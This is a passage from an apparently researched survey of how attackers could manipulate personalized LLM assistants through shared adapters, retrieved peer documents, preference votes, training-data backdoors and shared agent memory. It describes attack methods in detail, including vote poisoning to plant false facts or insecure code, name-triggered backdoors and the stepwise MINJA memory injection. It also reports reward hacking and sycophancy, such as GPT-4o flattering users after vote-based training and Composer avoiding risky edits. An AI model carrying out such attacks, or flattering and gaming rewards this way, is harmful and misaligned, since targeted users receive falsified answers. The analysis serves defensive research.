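1. The provider groups the people willing to share into 50 clusters according to their histories and picks the most active person in each cluster as a "sharer".
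2. It trains an adapter on each sharer's history and splits it into pieces, one for each layer of the model.
3. It trains a gate for each piece, a list of numbers that indicates what kind of text the piece is suited to.
4. It runs the target user's history through the model. At each layer, it picks the pieces whose gates best match the model's internal activity and adds them together, with more weight on better matches.

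The target user's finished adapter is made entirely of parameters from sharers. Tan and colleagues report that such adapters performed almost as well as ones trained separately for each person, averaging 99.28% of their performance on classification tasks, while using about a seventh of the computation and 1/38 of the storage.

An attacker who writes more than anyone else in the target's cluster would become its sharer, because the rule selects whoever writes the most. The developers also tried other selection rules, with similar accuracy. The attacker's options then depend on who trains the pieces. If the provider trains them from the attacker's texts, the attacker controls only the texts. If sharers upload finished pieces and gates, the attacker could fit a gate to the kind of text the target writes and attach a piece that does something else.

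Tan and colleagues describe the sharing as safe because sharers protect their privacy by revealing only part of their adapters. That doesn't protect the person who receives the pieces, and Tan and colleagues also warn that bias in one user's data could spread through the community. Performance held up when sharers gave only 20% of their pieces, and a product-rating model did best with just 30 sharers. Both results are good for efficiency, but they also mean that a few contributors can supply pieces to a great many personal models.

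*Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence. The researchers combined five specialized language models with one they had made malicious, using several methods. When a router chose one model to answer each question, average performance fell by up to 21.7% with one kind of router and up to 35.0% with another. When they merged the models' weights, the largest drop was 8.1% with one method, while another showed no average loss because it admitted a model only if it improved performance.

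Per-Pcs uses gates to choose pieces and then merges them. Merging probably dilutes a bad piece. But the gates measure how well a piece matches the target user's text, and Per-Pcs has no step that rejects a piece for making the answers worse. The malicious models in the experiment gave wrong or unsafe answers to everybody, so the results do not show how well a piece aimed at one person would work.

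### Putting similar people's documents in the prompt

CFRAG changes only the prompt, whereas the methods so far change a reward model or a language model's weights. *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a journalist who wants a headline for an article. The system could infer from the journalist's own earlier work that "she" in the article meant Hillary Clinton. It could also infer from similar users' work that "his" meant Donald Trump, so it wrote a more accurate headline.

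To find similar users, CFRAG first needs a user embedding, and no one has labeled which users are alike. It gets around this by contrastive training. The system makes two altered versions of each user's history, by keeping a continuous 70% of the documents, masking 30% of them, or shuffling a stretch of 30%. It then trains an encoder so that two versions of the same person's history have similar embeddings and versions of different people's histories do not. The loss for user u is

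L = −log [ exp(cos(e′_u, e″_u)/τ) / Σ_v exp(cos(e′_u, e″_v)/τ) ] + the same term with the two versions swapped

Here e′_u and e″_u are the embeddings of the two versions, cos is cosine similarity, τ is a temperature, and the sum runs over other users in the same training batch. The loss is low if u's two versions are much closer to each other than to other users' versions.

The system then takes the users whose embeddings are most similar to the target user's and picks five documents from each one's history, based on the request and the target's tastes. A second model ranks all of these documents, and the top five go into the prompt. The target counts as the first of the similar users, so the ranking includes their own documents as well as the borrowed ones.

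An attack would work only if the fake account were among the handful of users most similar to the target, its document suited the target's likely request, and the ranking model scored that document above the others. The contrastive training may make the first condition easier to meet. It trains the encoder to treat a history with missing or reordered documents as belonging to the same person, and a partial copy of the target's history closely resembles such a history. If an attacker copied most of the target's published articles and added a false one, the encoder might therefore represent the fake account and the target very similarly. In the headline example, the false article could suggest the wrong person for "his".

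The attacker may not need to know which encoder the provider uses. In the attack on a social media feed in *The Like Trap*, posts computed with one embedding model generally also worked on a system that used another. Posts written with GPT-5.4-nano were the most effective, whichever language model the victim used. A feed is a different setting, but its content is also selected by similarity to the user.

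*ClusterRAG* (Nkhata, Oyshi and colleagues, 2026) represents each user by the average embedding of their documents, groups users into clusters, and compares users only within a cluster. In the main experiments, it borrowed even more narrowly, from a single similar user, and put two documents in the prompt. One fake account that outranked every honest user in the cluster would therefore supply all the borrowed text.

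Both papers tested how much the borrowed documents add. ROUGE-1, used in the last three rows, measures how much the generated text overlaps with the words the user wrote.

| Task | CFRAG, own documents | CFRAG, own and borrowed | ClusterRAG, own | ClusterRAG, borrowed | ClusterRAG, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| Tagging a film (accuracy) | 49.4% | 53.4% | 64.9% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
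| Predicting a product rating (average error in stars) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.191 | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 0.190 |
| Title of a scholarly paper (ROUGE-1) | 0.464 | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.480 | 0.490 |
| Rewording a tweet (ROUGE-1) | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.514 | 0.507 | 0.521 |

The two systems used different language models, so their columns are not comparable with each other. Adding borrowed documents helped on every task in both systems. In CFRAG, most of the benefit of personalization still came from the user's own documents. For example, its accuracy at tagging films was 29.9% with no history, 49.4% with the user's own documents and 53.4% with borrowed ones added. The user's own documents also brought most of the benefit on four of ClusterRAG's six tasks, and borrowing reduced its error in product ratings only from 0.271 to 0.270. On the other two tasks,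 choosing citations and titling papers, borrowing brought more than half of the gain. ClusterRAG's citation accuracy was 63.0% with no documents, 64.5% with the user's own and 69.0% with borrowed ones added.

ClusterRAG's results also show how strongly another person's documents can affect a model's answers. The system tagged 52.0% of films correctly without any documents and 64.4% with only another person's documents, almost as many as with the target user's own. Some of that gain may come from seeing examples of the task, whoever wrote them. Either way, the model uses the borrowed text, so false text could presumably change its answers too.

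CFRAG did worse when Shi and colleagues had it borrow from random users instead of similar ones, and users who were only fairly similar helped less than the most similar. An attacker's documents would thus have to compete with those of the most similar users, whose honest documents are the most useful. Replacing the contrastive embeddings with a plain average of each user's documents raised the error in predicting product ratings from 0.28 to 0.34, almost the error without any borrowing. ClusterRAG uses a plain average but ranks similar users differently.

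Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, attacked a related kind of system, in which language-model agents represent both users and products. They simulated 100 users who rated films. Each agent kept a written memory and updated it after every interaction. The researchers took over a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents and had them spread an obscure concept, such as Letterist cinema. The concept reached other agents' memories, quickly at first and then more slowly. Letting users interact with more films at a time did not always spread the concept to more users, but it did eventually spread it to more films.

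This confirms that text from one user's agent can reach another's memory through products they have in common. It is weak evidence about CFRAG or ClusterRAG, because the attackers controlled far more accounts than one user could and in some cases replaced the agents' instructions. An agent also counted as contaminated if the concept appeared in its memory, whether or not its recommendations changed.

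### Describing a user by differences

CFRAG uses contrast to find similar users, while DEP and DPL use it to identify what is distinctive about one user. DEP and DPL assume that a user's preferences show most clearly in how that user differs from others. The task for both is to write a product review in the user's style.

Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, propose DEP. It takes a past review by the target user, finds other people's reviews of the same item, and turns them all into embeddings with a fixed model. It then averages the differences between the target and each of the m peers:

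e_diff = (1/m) Σ (e_target − e_peer)

This is the same as subtracting the peers' average embedding from the target's. Another network compresses the result and inserts it into the language model's input as a "soft prompt", a list of numbers in place of words. The model also receives the text of the target's past review and a compressed version of the target's own embedding.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions with no simple meaning, but one made-up trait shows what a false peer does. Suppose the target's review scores 0.6 for enthusiasm and four honest peers average 0.4. The difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the target is more enthusiastic than most. An attacker now posts three gushing reviews of the same item, each with a score of 1.0. The peers' average becomes

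(4 × 0.4 + 3 × 1.0) / 7 ≈ 0.66

and the difference becomes 0.6 − 0.66 ≈ −0.06. The target now looks slightly less enthusiastic than most people, although nothing about the target has changed. If the language model follows this signal, it will write cooler reviews for them.

The attacker has pushed the target away from the fake peers, whereas in all the borrowing methods the fake accounts pull the target toward themselves. An attacker who confused the two designs would therefore get the opposite of what they wanted. To make the target sound more enthusiastic, the attacker would post three flat reviews with a score of 0, which would raise the difference from +0.2 to about +0.37. A search for accounts that resemble the target would miss both attacks, because these fake peers don't need to resemble the target.

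In general, f fake peers with score x change the difference by

−f (x − p) / (m + f)

where p is the average of the m honest peers. On an item with 400 honest reviews, three fake reviews with a score of 1.0 would lower the difference from +0.2 only to 0.196. DEP's equal average therefore protects popular items well and obscure ones badly.

The other inputs limit the damage, since the fake reviews cannot alter the target's own text or embedding. Qiu and colleagues tested DEP with and without each input and scored the output with METEOR, another measure of overlap with the user's real review. Adding the difference improved the score by only 1.5% to 4.2%, depending on the type of product, when the model had the target's past text and embedding, but by 8% to 30% when it did not have the past text. A version that left out the past text, perhaps to save space in the prompt, would probably give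 an attacker more influence.

DPL, the earlier of the two methods, compares users in words. In *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), DPL picks eight of the target's past reviews. For each one, it sorts everyone who reviewed the same item into five clusters by the content of their reviews, then takes the most central person from each of the four clusters that don't include the target. A language model describes how the target differs from these four people in writing style, emotional tone and content. It then combines all the differences and the target's own reviews into a summary, which guides the new review.

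DPL does not take an average, so the arithmetic of the enthusiasm example does not apply to it. A fake review has no direct effect unless it becomes the center of a cluster. A few scattered fakes among a popular item's honest reviews would probably not become centers. But a compact group of fakes that differs clearly from the other reviews might form its own cluster, and its central member would then be one of the four peers, however many honest people had reviewed the item. In that case, DPL could be easier to manipulate than DEP on popular items.

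DPL's clustering contributes little to accuracy. On book reviews, choosing the four peers at random lowered ROUGE-1 only from 0.3318 to 0.3299, as did choosing the four least similar to the target. A provider could therefore draw peers at random from long-standing accounts and probably lose very little accuracy, and an attacker could no longer count on the system choosing a compact group of fake accounts.

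### What the attacker must know, and what a longer history changes

As with older recommenders, the target's public history helps the attacker, but a longer history also gives the system more of the target's own data to weigh against the attacker's.

| Method | What the attacker must know or guess | What a longer personal history changes |
|---|---|---|
| CoPL | How the target will vote when the system asks | Sharpens the match, which can help or hurt the attacker |
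| PReF | A taste the target shares with many other people | Improves the coefficients but not the components |
| Per-Pcs | What kind of text the target writes | Improves the choice of pieces but does not retrain them |
| CFRAG | Enough of the target's documents to resemble them, and the subject of a likely request | Provides stronger documents to compete with the borrowed ones |
| ClusterRAG | The same, or only the likely request if the target has no history | Provides more documents of the target's own, if the system uses them |
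| DEP | Which items the target has reviewed recently | Adds items that the attacker must also review, if the system uses them |
| DPL | Which past reviews the system will pick for a request | Makes better matches available, but the system still picks eight |

The attacks also differ in timing. For CoPL, PReF and Per-Pcs, the attacker's data must be in the pool before the provider trains the common parts. With CoPL, this is usually before the newcomer has voted, so the attacker has to predict the votes from what they know of the person. For the retrieval and contrast methods, an attacker can wait until the target has published something and respond to it. The false document or review takes effect as soon as the provider updates the store.

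In CoPL, a longer history does not always protect the target, because the scores are sums. Suppose the newcomer in the earlier example casts 16 votes and everyone's rate of agreement stays the same. The honest neighbors' scores fall to −8.0 and the fake account's to −1.6, raising its share from 55% to 97%. If the attacker had predicted only the first eight votes and matched the rest no better than an honest neighbor, the share would stay at 55%. If the fake account matched the last eight votes only at chance, the share would fall to about 21%. More votes therefore protect the target only if they cover something the attacker did not foresee, so a provider could reserve some unusual questions for this purpose.

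Tan and colleagues found that Per-Pcs generally did best, relative to the alternatives, for users with fewer than 20 items in their history. Users with more could have an adapter trained on their own data. This would take more computation and storage, but it would prevent other people from influencing the model through shared adapter pieces.

CFRAG's limit of five documents per user puts newcomers at a disadvantage. When the search covers the target and five similar users, a target with one document has one candidate against as many as 25 from the others, so other users' documents fill at least four of the five places in the prompt. A target with five or more documents has five candidates, which could in principle fill every place. But Shi and colleagues found that filling all five places from the target's own history gave poor results in the two tasks they examined, which is a reason for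 a provider not to do this for everyone.

Most of DEP's improvement came with the first past review, and later ones added less and less. If the system uses only the latest review, an attacker needs to post fake reviews of only one item. With eight past reviews, the system would make eight comparisons, each with its own set of peers, and the attacker would need to influence most of them to change the overall result. DPL uses eight reviews by default and chooses them based on the request, so the attacker must either guess what the target will write about next or post fake reviews of many more items.

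## Votes and chats that retrain the model for everyone

Most of the attacks described so far require the attacker to resemble the target, or to have rated, bought or reviewed the same things. Neither is necessary when a provider retrains the base model on users' votes, because the votes change the weights used to answer everyone. A private profile, memory or adapter gives little protection. For example, if strangers' votes have trained the base model to repeat a false claim about a medicine, a user whose private notes record a preference for short answers without jargon will still get the false claim, but in short, plain sentences.

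### From a thumbs-up to new weights

A vote on an answer leaves a record with three parts: the prompt x, the answer y, and a label f, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. A provider can train on such records with a method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which minimizes

1 − σ(f · β · (r − z₀)), where r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before training. So r is positive if training has made the answer more likely. z₀ measures how much training has changed the model overall, β is a constant, and σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as upvoted answers become more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

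DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) needs two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and minimizes

−log σ(β · (r_preferred − r_rejected))

A third route uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has the model write answers to a prompt, rates them with several reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

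In all three methods, training on one prompt changes weights that the model also uses to answer other prompts. This makes feedback worth collecting, but it also means that one user's vote can change the answers another user gets.

### Which assistants learn from their users

*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the assistants that collect conversations to improve their answers. Meta says that information from people's interactions lets it continuously improve its AI features.

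Three companies give more detail, in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. These were their rules for consumers in August 2026:

| Service | When chats may train the model | What a vote or other feedback adds |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Unless the user opts out; never in Temporary Chat | The whole conversation may train models, even after an opt-out |
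| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it; never in incognito chats | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Gemini apps | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on; never in temporary chats | With the setting off, Google may still use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |

These permissions do not mean that a given vote will be used to train a model. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. To improve its models, Google also has human reviewers read some of the chats, judge the answers and suggest better ones.

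According to Bot Mutiny's *Google AI Training Opt-Out for Search History* (2026), Google announced on November 30, 2026 that users of its search services will be able to keep their search history while opting out of AI training on future activity. A policy from earlier in the year did not let them do both.

These settings control what a user contributes, but the user still receives a model trained on other people's chats and votes. The same is true of a company that keeps its employees' data out of training but uses the same base model as the public. Opting out may therefore be sensible for privacy, but it doesn't protect against manipulation by other users.

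Anthropic separates feedback from the voter's user ID before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. This protects the voter's privacy, but a provider that wants to limit or screen one account's votes has to do so before removing the link to the account.

Cursor, a maker of programming tools, retrains its coding model Composer as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer learns from what users do, such as keeping its edits or sending a dissatisfied follow-up, rather than from votes. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, and tests the new version for regressions before release.

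A short cycle would let an attacker check several times a day whether a change had gone through. But Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and needs large batches to show progress, so a few accounts would probably have little effect on average behavior. Both points are inferences, since the article does not discuss attacks. Composer has picked up unwanted habits even without an attacker. At one point it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward could not penalize code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward.

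### When votes made ChatGPT flatter everyone

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

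The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment is that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial separately, so the votes were probably only part of the cause. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

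OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Automated evaluations generally looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that the new training rewarded, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing that the votes themselves were misleading.

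The episode suggests that votes can help change a commercial model for everyone and that the change can pass the provider's tests. It is not evidence that one person could do the same, because nobody was attacking ChatGPT and the votes came from its users at large. OpenAI responded within days to a change in tone that anyone could notice, but a false claim about a subject few people ask about would probably last longer.

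### Rewarding an answer the attacker cannot write

Earlier experiments on poisoning preference data mostly assumed an attacker who could write both the question and the model's answer. One example is PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues for attacks during preference tuning. An ordinary user can only write the prompt and vote on the answer the model writes. If they ask about an animal that doesn't exist, a good model will nearly always say it doesn't exist, which leaves no false answer to vote for.

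Hillel and colleagues got around this in *LLM Hypnosis* with a prompt under which the model may give either the true answer or the false one. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the true one. They identify three conditions for the attack to work:

- The attacker's prompt must be similar to the question that other people will ask, or the lesson will not carry over.
- The model must give the false answer reasonably often, or there will be nothing to upvote.
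- The model must not give it every time, or the upvote will teach the model nothing.

A simplified model with only two possible answers shows why even odds are best. Let p be the probability of the false answer. The attacker gets to upvote it in a share p of attempts, and each upvote pushes the model toward it by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

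p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so an attacker needs roughly a twenty-fifth as many attempts when p is 50%.

Getting the models to give the false answer about half the time was easy. GPT-5 gave it in 43% of trials, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47% and Zephyr-7B in 68%. The researchers did not retrain GPT-5, so its trials tested only this first step.

For the second step, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, and checked the findings on Qwen. They simulated the attacker's votes and mixed them with a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The standard mixture had 2,000 records, a tenth of them poisoned. They then asked the target questions without the attacker's prompt, either as a choice between a true and a false statement or as an open question. All the results in this table are for KTO.

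| What the votes promoted | Kind of test | How often the model chose or produced it |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about invented entities | Two choices | 51%, up from 5% |
| The same, with the target question added to the attacker's prompt | Two choices | 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | Two choices | 81%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | Two choices | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 60% |
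| False facts, with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |

The insecure code did not check that a website was what it claimed to be, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. Scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a provider who looked only at those scores would have missed the attack.

The last row shows the attack's main weakness. The model did not repeat the false facts in its answers to open questions with the standard mixture or with other mixtures of up to 5,000 records. Even when half of 10,000 records were poisoned, it repeated them only 16% of the time. Users rarely offer an assistant a false statement to choose when they ask a question, so the high two-choice figures are weak evidence of what they would read.

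The researchers also tested a more powerful attacker, who could put false answers to the target question directly into the training data. With the same number of poisoned records, the model gave the false answer to 97% of two-choice questions and 93% of open ones. So an attacker who wants to teach the model a new fact is seriously limited if they can't write the answers or attach them to a plain question.

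This handicap mattered much less with code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the insecure version, so the votes only had to shift it from one existing behavior to another. By the same reasoning, an attacker would probably find it easier to make an assistant favor one of several well-known brands than to teach it about a new one. Voters may also exaggerate their preferences to pull a model toward their own taste, without promoting anything false.

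DPO was much less vulnerable than KTO. The researchers report that, on the same data about invented entities, the model picked the false choice 11% of the time with DPO, against 51% and 65% with KTO. With DPO, it gave false answers to 5% of open questions. These figures don't support the researchers' description of the two methods as comparable. They show that the choice of training method can matter a great deal, although one comparison on one small model doesn't establish that DPO is safe.

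The experiments also did not involve a live product. A commercial provider may filter out suspicious votes, and Hillel and colleagues could not test such filters. They tried only a few false claims, and models with many more than seven billion parameters may behave differently.

### Does honest feedback dilute the poison?

One person could cast the 200 votes of the standard mixture by hand, but those votes made up a tenth of all the feedback, which is more than any single customer of a large assistant supplies. If a provider trains on 10 million votes, an attacker would have to cast 100,000 for an attack that needs 1% of them, while 100 might be enough for an attack that needs a fixed number.

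Hillel and colleagues found evidence that the attack depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% without poisoning. They suspect that the poisoned records all push the model in the same direction, while most of the clean ones cover other topics and so don't counteract them. However, the 34% baseline means the model was already uncertain about such news, and the test again used two-choice questions.

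Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on this point, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Here the trigger made the model produce gibberish. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

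Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a base model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. They note that earlier work, including PoisonBench, often reported the share of poisoned data without testing what happens when the mixture changes.

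In these experiments, the attacker wrote the poisoned text, which a voter cannot do. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages. When they continued one kind of training on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, which suggests that the order of training matters as well as the amount of clean data.

Other results suggest that an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. Rando and Tramèr reported in 2023 that they could not plant a universal backdoor through human feedback when they poisoned less than about 5% of the preference data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that the number of false preference pairs an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

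Yang, Xu and Lai themselves study an attacker who reverses labels that are already in the data. In a simplified version of DPO, each reversal shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, no longer than 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

‖g†‖ / (2β)

reversals, where g† is the gradient of the loss on the original data, evaluated at the model the attacker wants. Its length ‖g†‖ measures how strongly the original data would push training away from that model.

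The formula may reconcile the two sides, though this is an inference that none of these studies tested. The gradient g† is mostly a sum over the honest comparisons. If many of them bear on the attacker's claim, the sum and the number of reversals needed both grow with the dataset, but if hardly any do, more honest data adds little to either. Millions of users vote on whether answers are polite, but few or none vote on an invented animal or a three-person company. Obscure subjects would then be the easy targets, as obscure items are in recommender systems.

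Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a second copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other people without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael, and in none that mentioned someone else or no one.

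Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine a task (continuing a list) with a name. Trained on these alone, the model attributes the odd behavior to the task and not to the name, so nothing happens in ordinary conversation. The clean examples show the same task without the odd behavior, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simple statistical model, the strength of the behavior when someone mentions the name is

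L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, from 0 to 1, is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the name. With the values the researchers use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to about 0.76. Adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

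The experiments mostly support this. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, while replacing half of them only weakened the effect. The effect also required at least about 500 poisoned lists, however many clean ones the researchers added. When the poisoned share was very low, adding more clean data reduced the effect again.

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model predicts ordinary text after training on poisoned data. That damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. A model trained on data with a tiny poisoned share can therefore be almost undamaged by this measure and still contain a working backdoor.

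These results give a provider little reason to rely on the volume of user data for protection. Dilution probably works against someone who wants to change how the assistant treats everybody on a common subject. It is much less certain to work against an attacker with one victim in mind, who would use a rare subject or a specific trigger.

### Can an attacker single out one person?

The simplest way to target one person is by topic. If the target is the only person likely to ask about a certain small business, a local dispute or a rare combination of illnesses, a false answer on that topic will affect mainly them. The attack by Hillel and colleagues works this way, changing answers about a chosen entity while leaving general performance alone. But it rarely affected answers to open questions about facts, which is how the target would probably ask. Changing which familiar option the assistant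 recommends in that situation looks more feasible, based on the results with code.

The other way is to use a trigger that matches the target. Personalization makes this more plausible because many assistants put a profile of the user in the prompt. If the profile contains the target's name, job and city, the trigger will appear in every conversation without the target typing it.

The experiments with Michael are the closest evidence that a name can work as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues also trained one model to respond to five names with five different languages. The effect extended beyond lists of numbers and German. Another experiment used 600 examples that gave Michael outdated names for birds. Qwen3-8B trained on these alone answered Michael in a 19th-century manner 8% of the time. When they added 20,000 examples that gave other users current bird names, the rate rose to 72% for Michael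 and stayed low for other names.

In a third experiment, the trigger was a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A product may well put the user's profile there. The poisoned examples came from a model gaming the grading of simple tasks. After training on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were poisoned, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers, such as harmful ones, 15.7% of the time under that system prompt, compared with 4.5% under a normal one. A similar system prompt the model had never seen raised the rate to 9.5%. An attacker might therefore not need to know the exact wording of a profile, though someone with a similar profile could also be affected.

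In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote or selected the training examples, and none used votes. The models were small, most of the experiments used a single common first name as the trigger, and the researchers did not check whether similar names also triggered the behavior. A real attacker would need a trigger rarer than "Michael" to avoid reaching thousands of strangers, but none of the experiments tested a combination such as a name with a job and a city.

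To do the same with votes, the attacker would have to get the target's details into rated conversations. They could mention the details in their own prompts or enter them in their own profile. Anthropic says that the conversation it stores with a vote includes any custom styles or conversation preferences, so such details could be stored, but it is unclear whether they would reach training. OpenAI says that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. This privacy measure would probably also remove many triggers of this kind. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that reveal where an example came from, but they leave testing this to others.

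The contrast that made the attack work might already exist in a large product. If many people ask the assistant for similar things under different names, their honest conversations resemble the clean data in the experiments. An attacker would then need to supply only the poisoned data. This is an inference from supervised training, and it may not hold for votes.

An attacker can reach a group more easily than an individual if the provider trains a separate version of the model for that group. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations, using interactions from specific populations. If such a version started from a fixed base model and learned only from the organization's members, it would protect the organization from outsiders but give each member more influence over the others. A hundred misleading interactions make up 0.001% of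 a pool of 10 million but 10% of a pool of 1,000, and a colleague who knows exactly what the target works on could supply them.

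## Memory shared between users of one agent

A false claim in a shared memory can reach another user within minutes, because the agent can use it without retraining. The agent stores records of past tasks. When someone makes a similar request, it adds the most relevant records to the prompt as worked examples, which the model tends to follow. Colleagues are the most likely to share such a memory. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Tag, an agent for the workplace chat service Slack. One agent serves everyone in a channel and builds a lasting memory of the channel's context.

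### Write, retrieve, act

Yang and colleagues describe such an agent in three steps. Suppose user u has made request x, and the agent has given answer y and carried out actions a. The agent writes the result into the shared memory S:

S′ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

When another user v makes request x′, the agent retrieves records z from the memory and acts on the request and the records together:

z = R(S′, v, x′)

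answer = f(v, x′, z)

In the simplest design, the retriever R ignores which user v is asking and returns the few records most similar to the query x′. Suppose R returns three records from a memory of 1,000, and an attacker has stored five about a patient nobody else has asked about. When v asks about that patient, the attacker's records will probably fill all three places, although they are only 0.5% of the memory. As in nearest-neighbor recommenders, the attacker only has to fill a few places, so a large memory gives little protection.

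Deleting a false record is easier than removing the effect of a vote from a model's weights. But before the record is deleted, the agent may have summarized it or derived a general procedure from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites a 2026 study by Shang and colleagues in which removing harmful stored procedures restored little of an agent's lost performance. Removing everything derived from them as well restored more of it, but not all.

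### How ordinary requests can store false records

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that a regular user can plant false records in an agent's memory without direct access to it. Their attack, MINJA, redirects requests about one thing to another. For example, a request for patient A's prescriptions returns patient B's.

The attacker can't write the record, because the agent fills it with its own reasoning. MINJA gets the agent to produce the false reasoning itself:

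1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a plausible note that A's data is now in B's file. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, looks up B and stores the result.
2. The attacker asks similar questions with shorter and shorter notes. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples and supplies the missing part of the claim.
3. After four or five cuts the note is gone. The agent now stores a normal-looking question about A, together with reasoning that leads to B.

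The last record does the most damage because its question resembles what the target will ask, so the agent is likely to retrieve it. The target's own request contains nothing unusual.

The researchers tested a hospital agent that writes database queries (EHRAgent), a shopping agent (RAP) and a question-answering agent that they built themselves.

| Agent and task | Model | Attack requests that stored a false record | Later requests redirected |
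|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, patient records (MIMIC-III data) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, medications (eICU data) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% and 76.8%. Performance on unrelated requests hardly changed for the hospital and shopping agents, but fell by 10 points for the question-answering agent. The shopping agent stored only tasks that the user judged successful, but an attacker who is the user can judge their own tasks successful.

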